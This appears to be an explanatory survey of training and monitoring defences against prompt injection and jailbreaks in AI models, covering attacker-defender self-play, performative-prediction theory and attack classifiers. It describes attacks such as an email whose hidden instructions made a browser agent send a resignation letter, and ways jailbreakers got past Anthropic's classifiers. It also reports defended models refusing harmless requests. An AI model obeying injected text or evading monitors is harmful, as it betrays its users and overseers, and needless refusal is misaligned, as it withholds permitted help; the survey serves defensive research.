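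DAT has a clearer drawback, which is that it makes models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama's compliance fell from 66% to 46% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only knowledge would miss the problem. For Llama, the inner search on the original prompts alone lowered compliance to the same level, so the generated prompts were not the main cause.

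### Do the results hold for larger models?

DAT's tests used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and PIPETTE's ranged from 4 to 27 billion. Larger models may generalise better from varied attacks, but they can also understand more kinds of disguised attacks. Coverage is hard to measure on a robust model. AutoPI's sweep against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, too few to say much about which techniques the model resists.

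The best evidence from a large commercial model comes from GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside the models it attacked. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on tasks they had left out of training, including all agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks. In a separate exercise, where GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the model, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 96%.

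Training on attacks can therefore help a large model with unfamiliar tasks and stronger attacks. But the same attacker supplied the training attacks and most of these tests, so the tests may miss the same kinds of attack that the training missed. GPT-5.6 also withstood every human attack in a 2025 competition dataset, apart from one grading error, but those attacks were static and written for older models. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not.

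### Can a list include what nobody has thought of?

No list can contain every attack. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. They expect successful attacks to use a limited number of techniques, but they call PIAtlas's coverage "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee" and plan to revise its list as new attacks appear. A successful injection that fitted none of its six classes would count against the hypothesis. PIAtlas excludes some attacks by design, such as changes to images or audio that contain no readable instruction.

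A list can still reveal gaps in how developers handle attacks they already know about. Damianakis and Psounis found that common tests for agents cover only two to four of the six classes. They also cite a case at Anthropic, where developers knew that injections could arrive in tool results or in text pasted by a user. Training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in pasted text.

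Automated attackers can sometimes find attacks that aren't on the list. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. Wallace and colleagues report that this technique was new when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. PIPETTE's reward encourages such discoveries, but it can only reward techniques that its attacker tries. PIPETTE also attacks the original model only once, before the defensive training, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

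AutoPI counts a technique as covered after one success, but a defender has to resist every version of it. Training KataGo on the cyclic attack did not make it resist every version of that attack.

Another approach is to teach the agent a test that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. PIPETTE's second check is whether an action serves the user's request, and that request stays the same however the attacker words the injection. In He and colleagues' earlier study, adding this kind of reasoning to training on attacks cut the success rate of unseen static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. It helped less against a genetic search, whose success rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. The model still has to judge what serves the request while reading text that the attacker wrote. That judgment is hardest when a harmful action looks like part of the job, as in Lisichkin's test of Google's agents.

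## What happens when attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other?

A model trained against an attacker that also learns usually becomes harder to attack, even for some attackers it didn't train against. It improves less against kinds of attack that the training attacker never tried, and new attacks tend to follow each fix. Mathematicians have proved that such cycles of retraining stabilize under certain conditions, but language models and their attackers don't meet most of those conditions.

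### When retraining settles

A deployed model can change the inputs it later receives, as a spam filter does when spammers rewrite their mail to get past it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this effect. Let θ be the list of numbers that training sets in a model, and let Q(θ) be the deployment distribution once that model is in use. The developer deploys θₜ, collects examples z from Q(θₜ) and retrains:

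θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over Q(θₜ).

A **stable point** is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it is already the best one for the data it brings about. The **sensitivity** of the data to the model is the smallest ε for which

W(Q(θ), Q(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models. W is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

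Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is bowl-shaped and ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the loss isn't bowl-shaped, its slope can change abruptly, or ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never converge.

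Suppose a shopping agent predicts the average price that sellers will ask, and sellers raise their prices by 50 cents for every dollar the prediction rises. If the average price is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction, an agent that first predicts $0 will next predict $10, then $15, $17.50 and $18.75. It settles at $20, where the prediction is correct. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5.

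### Two learners that disturb each other

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several learners whose models all affect each other's data. One of their examples is ride-hailing companies that forecast demand while passengers compare prices across apps. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ρ = √( Σ (εᵢβᵢ/γ)² ) < 1,

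where εᵢ is the sensitivity of learner i's data to everyone's models together.

Now suppose two shopping agents work in separate markets, and sellers in each market watch both. Average prices rise by 50 cents for each dollar on their own agent's prediction and by 60 cents for each dollar on the other's:

θ₁ → 10 + 0.5θ₁ + 0.6θ₂
θ₂ → 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.5θ₂

If both agents start at $0, they both predict $10, then $21, $33.10 and $46.41, and each rise is 10% larger than the last. The matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) has an eigenvalue of 1.1, so it multiplies any change the two predictions share by 1.1. Either agent's predictions would settle if the other's stopped changing, but they never settle when both agents keep updating.

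In this example ρ is about 1.10, so the theorem gives no guarantee. But ρ can exceed 1 without divergence. If the second market's prices fell by 60 cents when the first agent's prediction rose by a dollar, ρ would be the same, yet the predictions would spiral in to a stable point. That case is closer to the relation between a defender and an attacker, since one side chases while the other moves away, so hostility alone doesn't make retraining diverge.

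Sometimes no single model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, and it is wrong every time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this by retraining on all past data, keeping every version of the model and choosing among the versions at random. In the example, predictions then gather near ½, and the squared error falls from 1 to about ¼. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture approaches stability if the training method does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data. This holds however strongly the data respond to the model, and it also holds for several learners.

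### Which conditions fail for language models?

The bowl-shaped loss is the first condition to fail, because a neural network's loss has many separate low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This fits how attackers behave, since they respond to what a model does. But the result still assumes that a small change in the predictions causes only a limited change in the data, and attackers can violate that assumption. If a developer changes the shopping agent just enough to reject one seller's message, the seller may switch to a completely different one.

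Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But attackers learn, so a company that went back to last year's model would face attacks that didn't exist then. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on the whole history of deployed models, but their guarantees for training methods require convex losses, which language models don't have. Every version of the theory also assumes that the developer can collect examples from deployment, but successful attackers have good reason to hide theirs.

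Even if stability were guaranteed, the model could be unsafe. Stability means only that no other available model would do better on the same data, and all of them might do badly.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model as both attacker and defender. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it as an attack. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. A separate judge model scores the result, and the game is zero-sum. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

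Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt drew a harmful answer that scored below zero, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The proof covers only harm that the judge detects, and actual training adds other rewards and may not reach equilibrium. Self-play has a similar guarantee in Go, but it did not prevent the cyclic attack.

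AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses separate models for the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. It also avoids a zero-sum setup, because in a zero-sum game the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

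The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a standard set of harmful requests. In PAIR, an attacking language model revises its prompt after each answer, and TAP explores several lines of revision at once. GCG produces strings of optimised gibberish. In the last column, AdvGame's own attacker gets ten tries per request.

| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
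| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame cut the success of its own attacker by 72% to 80% and that of PAIR and TAP by 74% to 84%, so its defenders learned to resist more than the attacker they trained against. They improved less against GCG, whose success fell by 43% on Llama and 59% on Qwen. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so the defenders never trained on unreadable strings like GCG's.

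Some of the improvement came from excessive caution. After AdvGame training, Llama complied with 70% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, down from 99%. Qwen's compliance fell less, from 100% to 94%.

Training against an attacker that didn't learn produced most of the benefit. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 69.6% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 16.6% after training against that attacker and 8.5% after training against one that learned. In a similar comparison by Liu and colleagues on the same collection of jailbreaks, a larger Qwen model gave harmful answers to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play.

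Self-RedTeam's defenders remained weak against attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming, in which one model plans such an attack and another carries it out, succeeded 88% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 80% of the time after training. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message, so this is another case where training protected poorly against attacks that took a different form from those used in training.

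PAIR, TAP and GCG revise their attacks against the finished defender, but none trains a new attacking model against it. In Go, a newly trained attacker still beat a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence. The figures in the table don't rule out that a newly trained attacker would beat this defender too.

*CoDeL* (2026) trained a prompt injection attacker and a defender together in AgentDojo, then tested the defender on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. Attacks in the first set succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against MetaSecAlign, the next best defence. Attacks in the second set succeeded 12.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the defender can resist unfamiliar attackers, although both sets build on AgentDojo, the setting it was trained in.

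### Why attackers run out of variety

A defender can learn only from the attacks its opponent tries. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. But *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports that in a similar experiment, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacks became less varied even though the defender was also learning.

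To find the cause, Tava ran 24 iterations in which an attacking model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and a judge marked which succeeded. After every second iteration, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. A second run froze the defender, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava measured the variety of the attacks by converting them to embeddings and averaging the distances between those written for the same request. The table gives this average as a share of its value before training.

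| Run | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both learn, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A learning defender delayed the attacker's loss of variety but did not prevent it. This may explain why the earlier results conflict, since an experiment that stopped at iteration 12 would have shown that a learning defender kept the attacker varied.

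The attacks most likely became more alike because the reward counted only success, the same reward that produces mode collapse. From the first iteration onwards, successful attacks were more alike than the full set. During the first 12 iterations, new attacks that resembled an earlier success also worked about 13 percentage points more often than others. Training then made such attacks more common. By the end of the run in which both sides learned, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time over the last six iterations, but attacks with other openings, which the attacker had mostly stopped using, still succeeded 52% of the time.

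Tava ran each version only once, and two runs with identical settings had diverged by the second iteration, so the exact delay is uncertain. The attacks also grew longer, which explains part of the measured fall in variety. Nobody has changed the reward in this set-up to test whether variety would return.

The defender didn't even become robust to the attacker it trained against. In the later rounds, it scored perfectly on its training measure, favouring the safe answer more than the original model did on every example checked. Yet 57% to 65% of new attacks still succeeded in the last four iterations. Each defensive update lasted only about 12 steps, so longer training might have worked better.

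### Attack and defence programs for robots

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to attack or defend a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot. In each of eight generations, one defence faced five attacks. The agents then read their opponents' code and the results before writing new versions.

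The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped it from finishing. The defending agent noticed that false obstacles, false speed limits and false stop requests all had the same effect, and wrote a recovery program that took over the controls. The car then finished all five drives. But the recovery program switched itself off if it detected another program sending commands to the controls. In the next generation, an attacker deliberately sent such commands, the recovery program switched off, and the car crashed. Over all 40 drives, the car reached its goal in 18, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6.

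The humanoid had to walk three metres. Benaharon and colleagues also ran each of the 40 attacks against an undefended robot as a baseline, and 30 of them stopped it. Against those 30 attacks, the defended robot completed only 11 of 90 walks.

The other 10 attacks had failed to stop the undefended robot, but the defended robot completed only 14 of 30 walks when facing them. Some defences may have created new weaknesses. Chance could explain part of the difference, because each attack had only one trial without the defence.

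These defences worked against particular attacks, but attackers often got round them within a generation or two. For example, after an attack fed the humanoid false tilt readings, the defending agent lowered the largest tilt it would accept from 0.35 to 0.22 radians, and the robot completed two of three walks. Later attackers falsified other readings and kept the errors just below the new limits. Benaharon and colleagues recommend also testing each new defence against old attacks, because it can interfere with an earlier defence.

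### The same cycle after release

AI companies now run a version of this cycle on their own products. Two days after OpenAI released Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, users were already sharing successful prompt injections. Fortune (2025) reported that October that one of them used hidden actions in a web page's buttons to put malicious links on the user's clipboard.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how OpenAI responded by using reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that learns from its own successes and failures. In one demonstration, recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but it followed those instructions and sent a resignation letter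 to the user's chief executive.

TechInformed reports that OpenAI released a newly trained agent with tighter safeguards after OpenAI's attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI keeps training new versions against its best attacker and, ITPro reports, prioritizes attacks that still work. This targets known weaknesses efficiently, but the agent's protection depends on which attacks the attacker tries. OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025).

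In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Outsiders can have ideas that an automated attacker lacks, as the contestants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did. But a bounty encourages reports only if the company accepts that a flaw deserves payment, and Google paid Lisichkin nothing for the attack on its code repository.

Defenders can start a patch from a single reported jailbreak. In *Rapid Response* (2024), the defender sees one successful jailbreak for each strategy, and a language model writes many variants of it to use as training data. More variants generally improved the defences, especially a filter fine-tuned on them. Because the variants all come from strategies the defender has already seen, they offer less assurance against a new strategy.

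### Is patching faster than finding a new attack?

Fast patching can limit the harm even if attackers always find another way in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on every harmful request might get only a few answers before it is patched, because a real misuse attempt involves other work between questions. A tester with a prepared list could ask every question at once, so the developer also patches during tests once a tester has obtained a set number of answers.

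Suppose an attacker needs V hours to find a new attack after each patch, and the developer needs P hours to notice the attack and patch again. The attacker then has a working attack for a share P/(P + V) of the time. If P is 24 hours, this share is 92% when a new attack takes two hours to find and 19% when it takes 100. An attacker who starts looking for the next attack before the current one stops working will have a working attack for a larger share of the time.

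Few public figures allow a direct comparison of how quickly attackers and defenders adapt. The December update to Atlas came two months after users shared their first injections, but it responded to different attacks, so the interval doesn't show how long a patch took. Google took up to a month to remove the flawed automation that Lisichkin reported in early June. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues' successful searches needed a median of at most 110 queries, or less than two hours at one query a minute, although these searches attacked other systems and had good feedback.

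The Go program KataGo needed about three months of training to resist two new attacks. The next attacker to beat it took 293 GPU-days to train, or about a month on ten GPUs.

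## Can a deployed system recognise inputs its training did not cover?

Developers have to notice an attack before they can patch the weakness it exploits. They can use three kinds of tool. A **drift test** checks whether traffic as a whole has changed, a **novelty score** measures how unusual one input is, and an **attack classifier** estimates whether one input is hostile. Drift tests and novelty scores miss many attacks because attacks can be rare and look ordinary. Attack classifiers work better, and companies now run them on live traffic, but they can also fail on attacks outside their own training distributions.

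### Has the traffic changed?

A two-sample test compares inputs from training with inputs from production and calculates how likely the difference would be if both came from the same distribution. Text and images are too complex to compare directly, so the developer first reduces each input to a few numbers, such as the probabilities a classifier gives to each possible answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one of these numbers at a time. Let F_P(z) be the share of training inputs on which the number is at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share in production. The test measures the largest gap between them:

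Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

It raises an alarm when Z is larger than chance would usually produce.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on images altered in various ways. The test on a classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. When every image was altered, it detected the change 64% of the time from 100 images and 86% of the time from 10,000. When one image in ten was altered, those rates fell to 25% and 66%.

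Attacks can be much rarer than one in ten. Suppose a company's shopping agents receive 10 million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and the rest still come from P. If ρ is the share of attacks and F_A describes the attacks alone, then

|F_Q(z) − F_P(z)| = ρ · |F_A(z) − F_P(z)| ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is 0.00001. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and each sample has 10 million messages, the test raises an alarm only when Z exceeds about 0.0006. The attacks can move Z by at most 0.00001, about a sixtieth of that threshold. The company would need about 37 billion messages in each sample to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

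Drift tests also detect changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test sets of a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes leaned slightly further to the right in one set, which did not harm the classifier's performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, warns that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. With language models, the cause may not be the inputs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes to the model, its tools and its refusal rules as other possible sources.

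Drift tests are still useful for finding broad changes, such as new topics or a new group of customers. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitor on a service with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the monitor compares structured descriptions of queries instead of their text, and these descriptions would probably leave out the exact wording that makes an attack work.

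### Is this input unusual?

A novelty score measures how far one input lies from familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice. Let e(x) be the list of numbers by which a model represents input x, μ_c the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ a matrix describing how much the numbers normally vary around these averages. The score is

distance(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

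Dividing by the normal variation gives a departure more weight where familiar inputs vary little. If two numbers vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1, being 5 units from average adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 25 for the second. Another method measures an input's distance to the nearest examples in a pool of familiar inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses this method for language models that make decisions.

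These scores depend on what the model has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way. The chance that a random dog had a higher Mahalanobis score than a random familiar image was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

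Developers can use the model's uncertainty as a novelty score, but a model can be confident about something it has never seen. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the methods based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar images can also make a model uncertain, for example when they contain several objects that could each be the right answer.

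An "anything else" class in the training data helps only with inputs that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters or mice, which are more closely related to the classes it had learned to recognise.

Even a perfect novelty score wouldn't identify attacks. The shopping agent's first message in Portuguese would be highly novel but probably harmless, while the message that makes the agent overpay may look like thousands of others. Attackers can also aim for this resemblance. Kaya designed an attack that keeps hostile inputs close to the distribution of clean ones, and it broke a wide range of published detectors without being tailored to any of them.

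### Is this input hostile?

An attack classifier learns from labelled examples of hostile and harmless inputs. It can be a separate language model that reads the text, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. A simple probe computes

p(hostile) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity, w and b come from training, and σ converts any number to a probability. The protected model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

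Attack classifiers often do well in tests because the test attacks come from the same collections as the training attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections of prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probes scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%. The probes had partly learned to recognise the collections, several of which contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe could therefore classify a prompt correctly from, for instance, its office email formatting. The drop can be much larger, as in *False Sense of Security* (2025), where probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

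An attack classifier moves the problem of distribution shift from the protected model to the classifier. This can still help, because the classifier has a narrower task and an attacker has to defeat both. But adaptive attackers have defeated both many times, including in attacks on the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Ten thousand false alarms for 95 attacks

Suppose the company's classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. Of the 10 million messages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless messages. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is less than 1%. In general,

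precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of messages that are attacks, TPR is the share of attacks the classifier catches and FPR is the share of harmless messages it flags. In a test where half the messages were attacks, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. To make half its alerts real in production, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 105,000 harmless messages.

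Published tests usually contain a larger share of attacks than a deployed system would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Their own detector did respectably on the usual measure, rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one.

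Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) observes that false alarms in production tend to come from legitimate work that looks like an attack. For example, engineers dealing with an emergency may use special access they normally never use.

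*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that companies often have to set their false-alarm rate by how many alerts people can review. If the shopping company's staff can read 1,000 alerts per 10 million messages, the company needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, and its classifier will catch fewer attacks than it would at a higher rate.

A second check can help. If it kept 95% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, but both may flag a harmless message that looks like an attack.

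### A guarantee for systems that can abstain

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that a system can limit its errors on any test inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker who knows everything about it. The system must be able to abstain, and it must receive a whole batch of test inputs before deciding which to answer. With the whole batch, it can detect when an attacker is repeating a successful input, which it couldn't do if it judged each input separately.

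Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from P.
2. It receives n unlabelled test inputs, which the attacker may have chosen after studying h.
3. It searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
4. It abstains on every input where the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such classifier.

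The proof assumes that some classifier in the set Rejectron searches gives the correct answer to every input, in training and in use. That classifier agrees with h on all the training examples. If h made many mistakes on the inputs Rejectron still accepted, the correct classifier would disagree with h there, and the search would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it should reject few new inputs from P.

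Let d be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, a measure of how flexible they are. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, the share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and gets wrong is at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

The share of ordinary inputs from P that it rejects is also at most ε. If d is 10, n is 10 million and δ is 1%, then ε is about 0.7%, or 70,000 messages in the batch. This limit is valuable against a seller who finds one winning message and sends it a million times, because at most 70,000 copies could succeed. However, the 100 rare attacks could all succeed without exceeding the limit. For a large neural network, d can be in the billions, in which case ε would exceed 1 and give no guarantee.

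The cost of the guarantee is abstention when the inputs are new. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

share rejected under Q ≤ share rejected under P + total variation distance between P and Q.

This distance is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If the company expands into a country where nearly every message is new, the distance is close to 1. Rejectron could then reject almost everything without violating the bound, so it would make few mistakes but be of little use.

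A shopping agent usually has to reply before the day's batch is complete. But Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the check can still be useful afterwards. For example, it could run once a day to flag earlier inputs for inspection.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Detecting that an input has been tampered with is nearly as hard as answering it correctly when an attacker can change the input only by a limited distance. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves this. Suppose a system either answers correctly or rejects the input whenever the attacker moves it by at most ε (a distance, not an error rate). Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects an input and still answers correctly when the attacker moves it by at most ε/2.

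If the original system accepts the altered input, the new classifier gives the same answer. If the system rejects it, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for an input that the system accepts, and gives the system's answer to that input. The search must succeed, because the unaltered input is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the unaltered input, so the system's answer to it is correct.

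The ability to reject inputs at most doubles the size of the changes a system can withstand, unless extra computing makes classification easier. Tramèr used this limit to check 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector reportedly withstood changes of size 2.9 on 75% of images, which implies a classifier that withstands changes of size 1.45 on 75%, but the best known classifier managed only 30% at that size. Most of the detectors had been tested only against static attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them.

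The proof doesn't show that detection is impossible. The search would take far too long, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier did. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to explain the results, because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. The proof also requires a distance measure under which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their sizes. It covers only attackers limited by that distance, so it doesn't apply to most attacks on language models. It also concerns systems that judge each input separately, so it doesn't conflict with the guarantee for Rejectron, which compares inputs across a batch.

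### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind this deployment. The researchers trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs that included three kinds absent from training: prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, published jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

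The table compares a simple probe that averages its score over every token, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
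| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because the harmless text diluted the signal. Suppose 100 hostile tokens each score +10 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1. The average is about −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which would be +10. But a longer prompt has more windows that could raise a false alarm. One probe that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

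Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A better design can therefore handle some kinds of shift without new data. The better design helped much less with attacks rewritten as stories, and the selected probe missed 42% of them. The model that wrote these attacks didn't revise them in response to the probe. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are revised in this way.

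Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model classifies the uncertain ones. One cascade had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

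At its false-alarm rate for short prompts, the selected probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of 10 million ordinary prompts. This helps explain why the cascade is more attractive than the probe alone.

### Classifiers around Claude

Anthropic's classifiers have a similarly narrow scope, mainly blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer as it was generated. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow.

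Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past this system by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. To save compute, it then had a less compute-intensive classifier screen everything first, and finally used a probe for that screening. When the probe finds something suspicious, the final system averages the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

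Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In the table, a serious weakness means that an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
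| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

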